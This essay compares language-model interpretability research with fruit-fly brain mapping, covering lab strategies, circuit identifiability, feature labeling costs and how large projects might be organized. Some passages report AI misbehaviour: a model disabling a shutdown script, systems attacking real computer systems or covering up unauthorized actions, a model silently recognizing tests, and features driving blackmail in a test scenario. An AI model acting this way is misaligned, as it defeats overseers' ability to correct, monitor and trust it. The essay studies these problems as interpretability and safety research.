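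The team's main rule is that every project needs a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that stands in for a problem expected in future ones. One example is a game in which some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to find it. Researchers can explore for a fixed period, and the team aims to know within two weeks whether an idea is working. It also starts with the method that takes the least effort.

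The team's study of shutdown shows why. Researchers had seen Gemini 2.5 Pro disable a script that was about to shut it down while it was working on math problems, which looks like self-preservation. The team investigated by reading the model's written reasoning and did not need to look at its activations. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused between two instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

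In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk the following day, Nanda presented the approach as his team's way of having an impact. The team invited other researchers to join and did not say that ambitious work should stop. It calls full reverse engineering one bet among several, but wants people to judge it by results on tasks, like any other method. The team says it wants its research to be useful within about ten years and takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within two to five.

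Some readers objected to that time limit. A commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to say in advance how their theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The history of connectomics partly supports both commenters. The fly map took eighteen years, which the team's limit would have ruled out, but FlyEM had to show results every two years. The team objects specifically to basic science "without clear milestones", and a long project can have milestones.

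### Anthropic follows

Anthropic had been the best-known organization pursuing the ambitious program. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that people not understanding how their own creations work was essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. He thought interpretability work was urgent because recent advances had made it possible to succeed before models became overwhelmingly powerful.

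On December 3, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team had mainly been working on a long-term effort to fully understand models by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favors research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and even 18 months is shorter than one of FlyEM's funding terms.

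One reason is that reading what a model writes may soon stop being enough. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, researchers will have to inspect the activations. The shutdown study at Google DeepMind worked because researchers could read Gemini's reasoning, so there is also a risk in relying on that method because it is the easiest.

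The team also has to investigate incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Finding out why often requires knowing what was happening inside the model at the time, which its answers may not reveal. The team also wants to predict how a given kind of training will affect a model's later behavior.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences instead of a list of features. The method starts with two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close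 to the original. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed cases where the model had registered that it was being tested but did not say so.

The training requires only that the sentences help the second copy, not that they be true, so the team checked its audit findings with other methods. The sentences are useful to an auditor, but they fall far short of the old aim because a sentence about one activation does not explain how the model computed it.

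Basic research continues. Lindsey lists the science of "model cognition and generalization" among the team's current directions and says the team now studies models at several levels of abstraction. The old program also went on during the year of the shift, and Anthropic's May *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports one experiment from it.

The researchers noticed that two features can look the same and do different things. Both examples responded to the word "green". When they suppressed one, the model's answer to a question about the color of grass changed from green to red, but suppressing the other made no difference. They then looked at which later features each one feeds into, and found that the second leads to features for the numerical codes that web pages use for colors. Suppressing it changed the model's answer when they asked for the code for green.

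A test of whether this works in general used ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the candidates. A perfect ranking scores 0, and guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| The passages that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
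| The passages, plus the later features it feeds into | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Ten groups is a small test, but the first two rows should worry anyone who wants to build a map out of features. The passages and the promoted words are the standard way to label a feature, but they were barely better than guessing for identifying which feature mattered. The researchers also used the method to identify which of several "desperation" features could push Claude Haiku 4.5 into blackmail in a test scenario, so this basic work already had a safety use.

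### The case for full understanding

Soon after Google DeepMind's announcement, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team published a reply, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, as a personal opinion. It argues by analogy with fixing software. A programmer can add print statements to a faulty program and guess from the output, or can open a debugger and see what each part is doing. Guessing often works, but it can leave the programmer with a wrong idea for a long time. The reply also argues that methods based on understanding should last longer, because nobody can tell when a new kind of model will break a safety method that works for unknown reasons.

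The OpenAI researcher also argues that progress in ambitious work can be measured. Researchers can replace a feature's real activations with ones predicted from its written explanation, or remove everything outside a proposed circuit, and see how much worse the model performs. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind.

Progress so far has been in finding simpler circuits. A well-known 2022 circuit for one simple language task needed more than two dozen attention heads (separate attention operations), each with 64 channels. OpenAI's sparse models handle tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The researcher admits the comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI trained new models to be simple, whereas the 2022 team had to work with an existing model.

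One commenter on that post questioned what "full understanding" could mean. If it means that one person can answer any question about a model, the goal is out of reach because models contain too much detail. If the person may look up the relevant part each time, they still have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere changes the answer. If a good approximation is enough, the commenter saw no reason to call the goal ambitious. This seems to be the strongest objection to the program as people usually describe it. Researchers could avoid this objection by stating in advance how much they intend to explain, as the fly mappers did when they stopped at a threshold and published the share of connections they had traced.

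Others think the whole approach of mechanistic interpretability is a mistake. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in a 2025 AI Frontiers article that neural networks are complex systems whose behavior may not be explainable by an account of their parts short enough for people to understand, and that researchers should begin with the high-level patterns in a model's activity. A long-time skeptic linked to the article under Google DeepMind's post and called the failure of the ambitious approach "entirely foreseeable".

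Chris Potts of Stanford University responds to skeptics of this kind in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025). He argues that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things, because people designed and built them and they are closed and deterministic. Biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and he thinks AI researchers should be as ambitious. He accepts that present methods of explanation may not be the right ones.

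### Are neurons readable after all?

Researchers had turned away from single neurons because they thought a network packs many concepts into too few of them. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its own evidence.

The most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata re-examined it and concluded that it detects a V shape common to both. He also revisited the network's last layer, where almost no neurons had made sense. He blames the network's design, which overloaded its later layers, and the weak tools of the time. He reports that with ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He thinks most neurons in today's largest language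 models are understandable too.

The essay is presented as a working hypothesis. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, one researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year, while Potts considered it little more than a hunch. Potts is not hostile to interpretability, so his doubts carry more weight than most. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the top models.

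Goodfire published more detailed evidence in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and released an atlas of its neurons. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They found that most neurons have one main role, and the rest usually have a small number. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron they studied, and the team tested the descriptions in three ways:

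- A second model, given only the description, told passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.
- When the team switched a neuron off and put simulated activations in its place, it recovered 73 percent of the damage that could be recovered. This covers only the neuron's strong activations.
- The descriptions were good enough to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

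The results are impressive but look a little better than they are. Random text is easy to tell apart from the passages that activate a neuron most. Bushnaq's warning also applies to the 2.9 percent figure, because a small rise in a good model's loss can be equivalent to undoing a lot of training. The neurons have most of their effect when they fire strongly, but the team's descriptions are less precise for weaker activations.

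Researchers at Anthropic's fellowship program reached a similar view of neurons and tested them on practical tasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that chosen neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Neurons steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did, which is a good result for something already present in the model. These comparisons are a fair test of the kind Google DeepMind's team asks for.

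If Cammarata is right, a mapping project would have a fixed list of parts to work through, which autoencoders never provided.

### Describing one model completely

No group appears to be running a staffed, multi-year project to describe a single model completely, the way Janelia set out to map a fly. Goodfire's atlas comes closest. It covers one model and uses agents to write the descriptions, much as connectomics used software for the first reading of its images. But it describes neurons one by one, with only a couple of circuits worked out as examples. Goodfire presents it as evidence that neurons are a sensible unit to study and has not promised to describe the whole model.

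An OpenAI researcher who defends ambitious interpretability work has suggested a natural target, an interpretable version of GPT-1, the company's first large language model, from 2018. GPT-1 had about 117 million weights, which is tiny by today's standards. The researcher expects that studying the interpretable version would teach people how to do the same for GPT-2. The proposal has no staff, budget or date. It would also mean training a new, simpler model of similar ability, so the original GPT-1 might stay unexplained.

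A commenter on the same post went further and circulated a proposal for a laboratory devoted to small models. It would fully understand language models with one layer, then two, then four, before moving to larger ones. FlyEM progressed in a similar way, from one column of the medulla to seven and then to a third of the brain. By contrast, Google DeepMind's team holds projects on tiny models to a higher standard under its guidelines, because the quirks of tiny models may not carry over to leading ones.

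Even small models are not easy to interpret. In January 2026, a collection called AlgZoo offered researchers models that nobody had interpreted, each with fewer than 1,500 weights.

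## Where does the comparison between brains and neural networks break down?

Janelia's team spent eighteen years obtaining the wiring diagram of a fly. The developers of a neural network have its wiring diagram as soon as training ends, because the weights specify it. An interpretability project can therefore skip this step, but it then runs into problems that brain mappers did not have.

### Access

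*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (Chris Olah, 2021) describes why artificial networks are easier to study than brains. A researcher can record how every neuron responds to millions of inputs, without noise, and return later to the same, unchanged neurons. The weights also show how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits, which the fly connectome does not. Researchers can all study the same network, whereas neuroscientists working with different flies are studying different brains. Olah could recognize individual neurons of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, when a colleague elsewhere posted pictures of them.

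Experiments are also much easier to run on neural networks. Shiu and colleagues needed living flies to test their model's predictions, whereas a few lines of code can switch off any neuron in an artificial network or set it to any value. Sharkey and colleagues write that this level of access and control is "simply not possible in biological systems".

An interpretability project has no equivalent of the 13 months that seven microscopes spent imaging the male fly, or of the years of engineering that made those microscopes reliable. Brain mappers needed patient funders partly because they had to pay for equipment long before they had a map to show. Interpretability researchers can get results within weeks and test each entry in a map as they make it.

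Making the weights readable still costs money. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters to make Gemma Scope 2, a set of autoencoders and related tools for its open Gemma 3 models. That is about 55 times as much data as the MICrONS microscopes produced. But the company can recompute its data, while the MICrONS mouse's brain could be sliced only once.

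Even rerunning an experiment on a neural network takes some care. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) repeated the same interventions on small language models with a different batch size, using low-precision numbers. The gap between the scores of two competing answers moved by as much as 0.5, and the study included questions where that gap was only 1. An interpretability project would have to keep such settings constant, much as the Allen Institute did with the angle of each mouse's head.

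According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, neural networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because they are opaque. The microprocessor experiment supports this, since complete records of a chip did not reveal how it worked.

### Neurons have edges

Rubin could call the connectome a well-defined problem partly because each neuron has a natural boundary, a membrane that exists whether or not anyone has traced it.

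According to Sharkey and colleagues, reverse engineering a neural network involves splitting it into parts, describing the parts and testing the descriptions. The fly brain that researchers mapped was already divided into cells. Neural networks do not divide naturally into their architectural pieces, such as neurons or layers, so researchers have to choose a method for splitting them, and the parts they get depend on that method.

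Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. With about 131,000 features in each autoencoder, the runs shared only 30 percent of their features. Researchers also choose how many features an autoencoder has, whereas the number of neurons in a fly does not depend on how researchers study it. The language model Gemma 2 9B, for example, has been studied with autoencoders of 16,000 features and of 131,000.

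Some features are more likely than others to reappear when someone trains a new autoencoder. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated this likelihood for each feature and found that the stable ones carried most of the information the model needs for its predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. As groups, they covered much the same regions of activation space in each training run but divided those regions differently. A map could therefore list the stable features one by one and describe the rest only by region.

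If a project used neurons as its units, as Cammarata's argument would allow, it would still have to work out which neurons explain a given behavior, and there may be several correct answers.

### Many explanations for one behavior

Researchers usually speak of finding "the" circuit for a behavior. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether there is only one. They borrowed the term "identifiable" from statistics to describe an explanation that is the only one to meet the field's criteria.

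They chose a task small enough to check every possibility. XOR takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute it, and then looked for explanations in both directions:

1. They ran every possible piece of the network on its own and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. There were 85 of these circuits.
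2. For each circuit, they looked for logical operations, such as AND and OR, that matched the activity of each neuron. On average, about 536 different sets of operations fitted one circuit, which makes 45,543 explanations in all.
3. They then started from the other end, with two algorithms for XOR, and searched for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps even when the researchers altered those steps. They found 159 perfect matches, and both algorithms had some.

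The same neuron can be interpreted as computing different logical operations, depending on the cutoff chosen for counting it as "on". Suppose a neuron outputs 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. With a cutoff of 0.3 it computes OR, and with a cutoff of 0.7 it computes AND. Both interpretations fit, as long as the interpretation of the next layer changes to match.

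In total, there were 45,702 explanations for six hidden neurons, most of them incompatible with each other. When the network's hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median count from the circuit-first method rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out.

These were toy networks. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. But networks trained on several logical tasks at once had fewer explanations, so the problem might be smaller in language models, which perform many tasks.

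Yavuz tested this on real but small language models, starting from an example by Goodfire. In that example, a model answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but after researchers remove 18 neurons, it says "Simba", the intermediate step. Yavuz wrote similar two-step questions for three models and selected 12 influential neurons for each question. Replacing those neurons' activations with the ones they have on the first step alone made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases.

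Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference alone. This happened much more often when the model had been unsure of its answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it had been confident (4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the threshold between the two after seeing some of the results.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behavior. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with the size of a model that, in large models, some are bound to give nearly the same output.

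*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) offers the most encouraging evidence. The researchers extracted 75 circuits for the same sequence-copying task from five Pythia research models, varying only how common the words were in the training data. The circuits looked different, but those found with rare words generally worked on common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most word-frequency groups were enough to recover at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. So at least some of the many circuits are variants of one computation.

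Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. The worm mappers did something similar when three people marked the synapses independently.

Fly researchers also get conflicting models, since trained copies of flyvis gave different predictions about what the T4 cells do. But the modelers all accepted the same wiring diagram, whereas interpretability researchers can disagree about which parts belong in the diagram.

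For some purposes, it hardly matters that several circuits can explain the same behavior. Méloux and colleagues point out that if an explanation only has to predict the model's behavior and help people control it, any of them might do. But contributors to a shared map can't merge their work if each finds a different valid circuit.

### No agreed rules of inference

Hu and colleagues argued in November 2026 that the field has no general logic for getting from an experimental result to a claim about a mechanism. They propose one, which amounts to six questions:

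- How much does the result depend on how the researchers measured it?
- Is the neuron, feature or circuit the right thing to study for this behavior?
- Does the model use the information, or merely contain it?
- What does the part do, beyond making some difference?
- How do the parts depend on each other?
- What stays the same across training runs, tasks and models?

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows why the question about measurement matters. A small model answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero cut its preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons did nothing. That would usually count as good evidence that the chosen neurons help the model recall capitals. But when Yavuz gave them the values they had taken on other capital questions, almost nothing changed. The neurons supplied a nearly constant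 signal that the model's answer depended on, and there was no sign that they carried information about particular capitals.

Hu and colleagues give an example of dependence between parts of the mouse brain, which prepares a movement in both hemispheres. When experimenters briefly silenced the planning area on one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, activity did not recover by the end of the planning period. Each side can hold the plan and restore it in the other, and experimenters could not have learned this by silencing only one side.

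Researchers disagree on how to test a circuit. A common method keeps every outgoing connection of the chosen parts, including those the circuit leaves out. Makou and colleagues found that this method can make a circuit look up to 85 percentage points more accurate than a stricter test does.

FlyWire could take corrections from more than 50 laboratories because the same standard applied to every correction. Interpretability groups have no such shared standard, so if they pooled their circuits now, they would have to argue about which ones to accept. A single team could agree on its own rules much sooner, but other researchers might not accept its results.

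### The specimen keeps changing

FlyWire's 2024 map of the fruit fly brain used images that Bock's laboratory had released in 2018. The delay did not matter much, because fruit fly brains had not changed in the meantime.

AI models do not last as long. Anthropic's researchers extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, and the company retired the model in July 2025, according to its *Model deprecations*. In February 2026 it retired Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Lindsey and colleagues had mapped in 2025. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that had learned to recognize tests, on November 30, 2026, after 14 months. Proofreading the hemibrain took about two years, so a team working at that pace on any of these models would have finished after Anthropic retired it.

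A good deal could carry over to the next model:

- **People and software.** These carry over best, as they did at Janelia, where the same staff and programs moved from one map to the next.
- **Feature dictionaries, in part.** *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) describes a way to move autoencoders between models, and *SharedSAE* (2026) proposes a single dictionary for several. Google DeepMind built new tools when it moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, but within the new family it adapted autoencoders trained on the base models to the chat versions, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.
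- **Algorithms.** Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the steps of a computation stayed fairly consistent across training and model size, although different components carried them out.
- **General theory.** *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* predicts laws about how networks learn. Such laws would outlast any model, but they describe broad averages and would not explain what a particular feature does.

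Labels for individual features probably transfer worst from one network to another. Fly researchers could match most of the neurons in a new animal to known cell types. But two autoencoders trained on the same network share only a minority of their features, so matching features between two different networks is likely to be even harder.

A project could also avoid the problem by choosing an open-weight model and staying with it, since nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Image researchers did this informally with InceptionV1. But the finished map might describe a model that few people still use, and its lessons might not apply to the newest models.

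### Ownership

Any lab can study fruit flies, so FlyWire's founders could map a second brain and use it to check FlyEM's map without FlyEM's permission. No outside group can do this with Claude or GPT, because the companies keep the weights private. Customers can send a model text and read its answers, but they can't see the activations that interpretability researchers need.

The owner also decides how long this limited access lasts. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and acknowledges that researchers then lose access to the model for ongoing and comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the weights for the long term and hopes to make past models available again at some point.

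An open consortium like FlyWire could work only on open-weight models unless a company gave it access to others. A team inside a company could map a leading model, but outsiders would have to take its findings largely on trust, whereas a laboratory that doubts a finding about the fly brain can check it in another fly.

Openly shared work needs better records too. FlyWire stores every past version of every neuron. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) reports that Neuronpedia's labels can change and carry no version number or date, so the study had to publish its own copy of the labels it tested.

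### Checking a million features

The closest parallel between the two fields is human checking. Suppose that a project extracts one million features, that one person spends five minutes on each, and that a working year has 1,800 hours:

1,000,000 × 5 minutes ≈ 83,000 hours ≈ 46 person-years

Checking a million features would take about 46 person-years, slightly less than the 50 person-years of proofreading behind the hemibrain. At $100,000 a person-year, it would cost $4.6 million. A team of 50 could finish in eleven months, while a typical Claude model is still publicly available. But Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and checking all of those would take about 1,400 person-years.

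Five minutes may be an overestimate of the time needed to check one feature's label. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, gave three experts software that laid out the evidence for each AI-written label, and the experts averaged between 0.47 and 1.08 minutes per judgment. One of the researchers later reviewed 233 of the features more carefully in about eight hours, or two minutes each.

| Assumption, for one million features | Hours | Person-years |
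|---|---|---|
| Five minutes each | 83,000 | 46 |
| Two minutes each | 33,000 | 19 |
| One minute each | 17,000 | 9 |
| Five minutes each, for a 1 percent sample | 830 | 0.5 |

The faster times may come with some loss of accuracy. The experts' agreement with each other was between 0.48 and 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers usually agreed on whether an explanation was plausible, but for only 70 percent of features did they agree on how the text that activates the feature relates to its effect on the model's output. Having two people check every feature would double the labor.

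AI has already removed most of the work of labeling features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a language model could label a million features for $200. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes AI agents that test a label on new text and then revise it. The agents cost between $0.006 and $0.13 a feature, or $6,000 to $130,000 for a million.

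### New errors

AI labels can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. In one of Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's examples, the first label described a feature as responding to expressions about technology and troubleshooting, but the agents' tests showed that it responded to informal French. The agents' revised labels beat the first ones for 64 to 83 percent of features, depending on the model that wrote them.

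Paulo and colleagues found that a label based only on the passages that activate a feature most strongly tends to be precise but wrong about weaker activations, while a label based on a wide sample can be too vague to be useful.

A more serious problem is that AI usually grades the labels too. When Kim and colleagues relied on automatic scores alone, 58 percent of the features with no coherent pattern were rated well explained. Their experts caught between 67 and 87 percent of such features. The test set leaned toward difficult cases, so the failure rate across all features may be lower. But when software extended each expert's judgments to all 16,384 features, it classed more than 40 percent as having no coherent pattern in every case. If that is roughly right, much of the labeling effort goes into features that have no good label.

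*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports a similar problem with reference answers. People reviewed 100 explanations that an AI judge had scored zero. In 43.5 percent of cases, the AI-written label used as the correct answer was poor, and in another 11 percent the judge was mistaken. Comparing an AI system's explanations with those of human experts does not fully solve this. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that the experts' explanations may be incomplete, and that an AI system may have memorized the published findings it seems to rediscover.

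Most of these studies used labeling models that are now old or were small to begin with, so today's best models probably make fewer mistakes. But there is still no independent way to check their labels. Someone proofreading a fly brain map can check the software's output against the image, but nobody has a list of what a network's features really mean.

People can check a sample of the labels, which is much cheaper than checking all of them. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a study of neuron labels in image models where careful sampling cut the cost of human ratings from an estimated $108,000 to $720. Checking 1 percent of a million features would take half a person-year and would show how often the labels are wrong, but it would not correct the labels for the other 990,000 features.

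A team could leave feature labels unchecked until someone needs them, much as FlyWire's laboratories at first corrected only the neurons they wanted to study. This would suit a researcher who already suspects a particular feature. It would be less useful to an auditor searching a model for problems nobody has thought of, because the auditor would have to rely on the unchecked labels to decide where to look.

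## How should a large interpretability project be organized?

How a project checks its labels partly determines whom it needs to employ. Checking every label in advance takes a staff that works through a list, while scattered laboratories can check labels as they need them. Brain mappers have organized their work in four main ways, each suited to a different interpretability task.

### Matching the form to the task

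A project team suits a product that its members can specify before they start, such as a description of a single small language model with every part listed, labeled and tested. FlyEM could work this way because it knew what a neuron was and could say how much tracing was enough. An interpretability team would also need to agree on a unit and a stopping point, or it could finish on time and produce little of use. Suppose a team had set out in early 2024 to label every autoencoder feature in one model. It might have finished in 2025, when Paulo and Belrose showed that a second autoencoder would have produced a largely different list.

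A consortium is better for checking and annotation, because outsiders notice mistakes that a team has stopped seeing. Laboratories could use their own methods to test the descriptions that Goodfire's agents wrote for the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and record corrections in one shared copy. This works if everyone accepts the same test for corrections and contributors get credit for making them. Neurons that no laboratory is studying would probably go unchecked. FlyWire had this problem until paid staff finished proofreading the brain.

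Shared data and tools need a permanent institute because they have to outlast the project that made them. The institute could keep a public, versioned archive of open-weight models with every published decomposition and label, and run computers on which anyone could repeat an experiment. Neuronpedia and the National Deep Inference Fabric already do parts of this.

An archive like that works only if many people want its data. Charles, Falk and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Community-Driven Big Open Brain Science*, observe that shared standards tend to emerge after the release of a dataset that much of a field wants to study. When the first human genome came out, researchers wrote tools for its file format, and later laboratories kept the format voluntarily because the tools already existed. Charles and colleagues think a reference dataset should be widely wanted, expensive to collect, and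 chosen by the community rather than by one institution. They worried that the Allen Brain Observatory did not meet the last criterion. But outside researchers have reused its surveys widely, so the choice of topic may matter less than whether the data are good and hard to get elsewhere. An interpretability institute would more likely fail by settling on a format too early or by losing its funder's interest.

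Competing grants make sense while the method is unknown. Researchers haven't settled whether neurons, autoencoder features or pieces of the weights are the right parts to describe. A funder could give several groups the same small model and the same tests, then compare their results after two years. It would have to accept that most of the groups will lose. It would also have to choose tests that measure what it wants to know. IARPA funded three competing teams in its MICrONS program but tested their algorithms, so the tests hardly measured the program's best product, its brain map. Competing grants can also leave behind several half-finished tools that don't work together.

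Much of interpretability is still at this last stage. Barez and colleagues describe six research orientations with different goals and measures of success, and they call how to divide resources among them an open, non-technical problem.

### The dispute over large bets

Neuroscientists disagree about how much of their field's money should go into single large projects. In The Transmitter's *Neuroscience needs to empower early-career researchers, not fund moon shots*, Dan Goodman argues that such a project could do harm even if it took no money from other research. An established scientist would almost certainly lead it, and would probably scale up an idea that had already been funded for decades. Younger researchers would go where the funding was and work out the details of someone else's plan. American scientists already wait a long time to run their own research. Their average age at their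 first R01, the NIH's standard grant for independent research, rose from about 35 in 1980 to 44 in 2020.

Goodman also thinks it is too early for a large bet. Many biologists agreed that someone would eventually have to sequence the human genome, so they might as well do it quickly. Neuroscientists have no such agreement about connectomes, whole-brain recordings or simulations. If any one bet will probably fail, he would rather place more of them. But he supports "medium bets" such as the Neuropixels probes, whose first version cost $5.5 million and whose third cost about $13.5 million. Projects of about this size continue. *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (The Transmitter, October 2026) describes how Davi Bock, whose images FlyWire used, wants to take his imaging technology to other areas of biology.

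David Markowitz, who managed MICrONS for IARPA, takes the other side in The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models*. He points out that the FlyWire map depended on Janelia's images, IARPA funding for tools and NIH funding for analysis, a combination nobody had planned. He proposes a private institute with hundreds of researchers and at least $1 billion to start. It would have permanent scientists and engineers, work to milestones, fund outside teams, and judge its staff by their impact rather than their number of papers. He expects it to support itself within a decade by selling applications. He says MICrONS researchers founded 12 companies that raised $170 million.

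The companies are good evidence that this kind of research can make money, but weak evidence that a larger institute would explain intelligence, since MICrONS had that aim too and fell well short of it. Researchers also finished the fly map without a billion-dollar institute. But Markowitz is right about permanent staff, as FlyEM's long-serving proofreaders show.

Richard Tsien of New York University prefers "medium science", which the Simons Foundation described in 2016. Several laboratories each do small science but work together in a loose federation. This takes a lot of communication, such as a weekly meeting where people present unfinished work to the whole institute, and students get advice from their supervisor's close colleagues. He thinks even large international programs could be built out of such groups. Mainen, Häusser and Pouget's plan for medium-sized collaborations adds a common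 target. The laboratories would all study one behavior and try to produce a theory of it within about ten years.

Most researchers seem to want a mix of large and small teams. Nearly all of the ten quoted in The Transmitter's *Should neuroscience focus on big team science or the traditional model?* saw a place for both, though several worried about the small ones. Michael Stryker, who has worked closely with the Allen Institute almost since its founding, would give big science no more than 10 percent of the total effort.

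Goodman's point about timing applies even more strongly to interpretability, because researchers don't yet agree on what the parts of a network are. A billion-dollar project would have to be designed around a guess about them. A Tsien-style federation would cost much less. Half a dozen laboratories could try to explain the same behavior in the same open-weight model, exchange students, and find out early whether their explanations match.

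### Focused research organizations

Another kind of medium bet is the focused research organization (FRO), a nonprofit that exists for a limited time to build one tool or dataset that other scientists need. Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques proposed the idea in 2020. The following year, Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, which starts FROs and sits on their boards. Convergent Research says on its *Get involved* page that it has secured almost $400 million from more than 30 funders. Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues (2025) write in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* that an FRO usually has 10 to 30 full-time staff and costs $20 to $50 million over three to seven years.

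Convergent first copied DARPA, the US military's research agency, which writes numerical milestones into contracts years in advance. The FROs could not predict the right targets that early, so they now keep one fixed overall aim, revise their near-term goals several times a year, and set "go/no-go points" at which they may abandon the project.

In *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, an interview from the Federation of American Scientists, Marblestone says that a project probably isn't right for an FRO if an existing institution could do it with more money. He wants applicants to say what they will build rather than which question they will investigate. The original proposal was to give each FRO about five years of funding up front, after which it would close or spin out. Rodriques calls the model "still an experiment". The US National Science Foundation has since announced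 a pilot program of up to $1 billion for independent laboratories, including FRO-style ones.

E11 Bio, which is developing the PRISM barcodes for mapping mouse brains, is the most relevant example. Convergent established it in 2021, according to Convergent Research's *E11 Bio* page, and it concentrates on one bottleneck, the cost of tracing neurons correctly. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, October 2025) reports a test on 10 million cubic micrometers of mouse hippocampus. With the barcodes, software could follow a labeled neuron about eight times as far before making an error as it could with ordinary single-color images. Roughly half of that improvement came from using the barcodes to find the boundaries between cells, and the rest came from using them to rejoin broken pieces, even across gaps like those left by lost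 tissue. E11 Bio released the data, software, laboratory methods and DNA for making the barcodes.

This is a strong result for a small organization in four years. But the eightfold figure compares two kinds of light-microscope image, whereas the huge cost estimates for a mouse connectome are for electron microscopy. The test volume was only about one 50,000th of a mouse brain. In 2024 Payne planned to increase the volume roughly tenfold each year, fast enough to meet his five-year forecast if the team stayed on schedule.

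An interpretability FRO could build a reliable decomposition tool or a fully described reference model. An FRO would be a poor way to find out whether neurons or features are the better unit, because the answer can't be listed as a product. Hiring would also be harder than in neuroscience. Marblestone and colleagues say that FROs struggle to compete with big technology companies for some highly paid positions, and AI companies employ many of the people this project would need.

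### A five-year project on one small model

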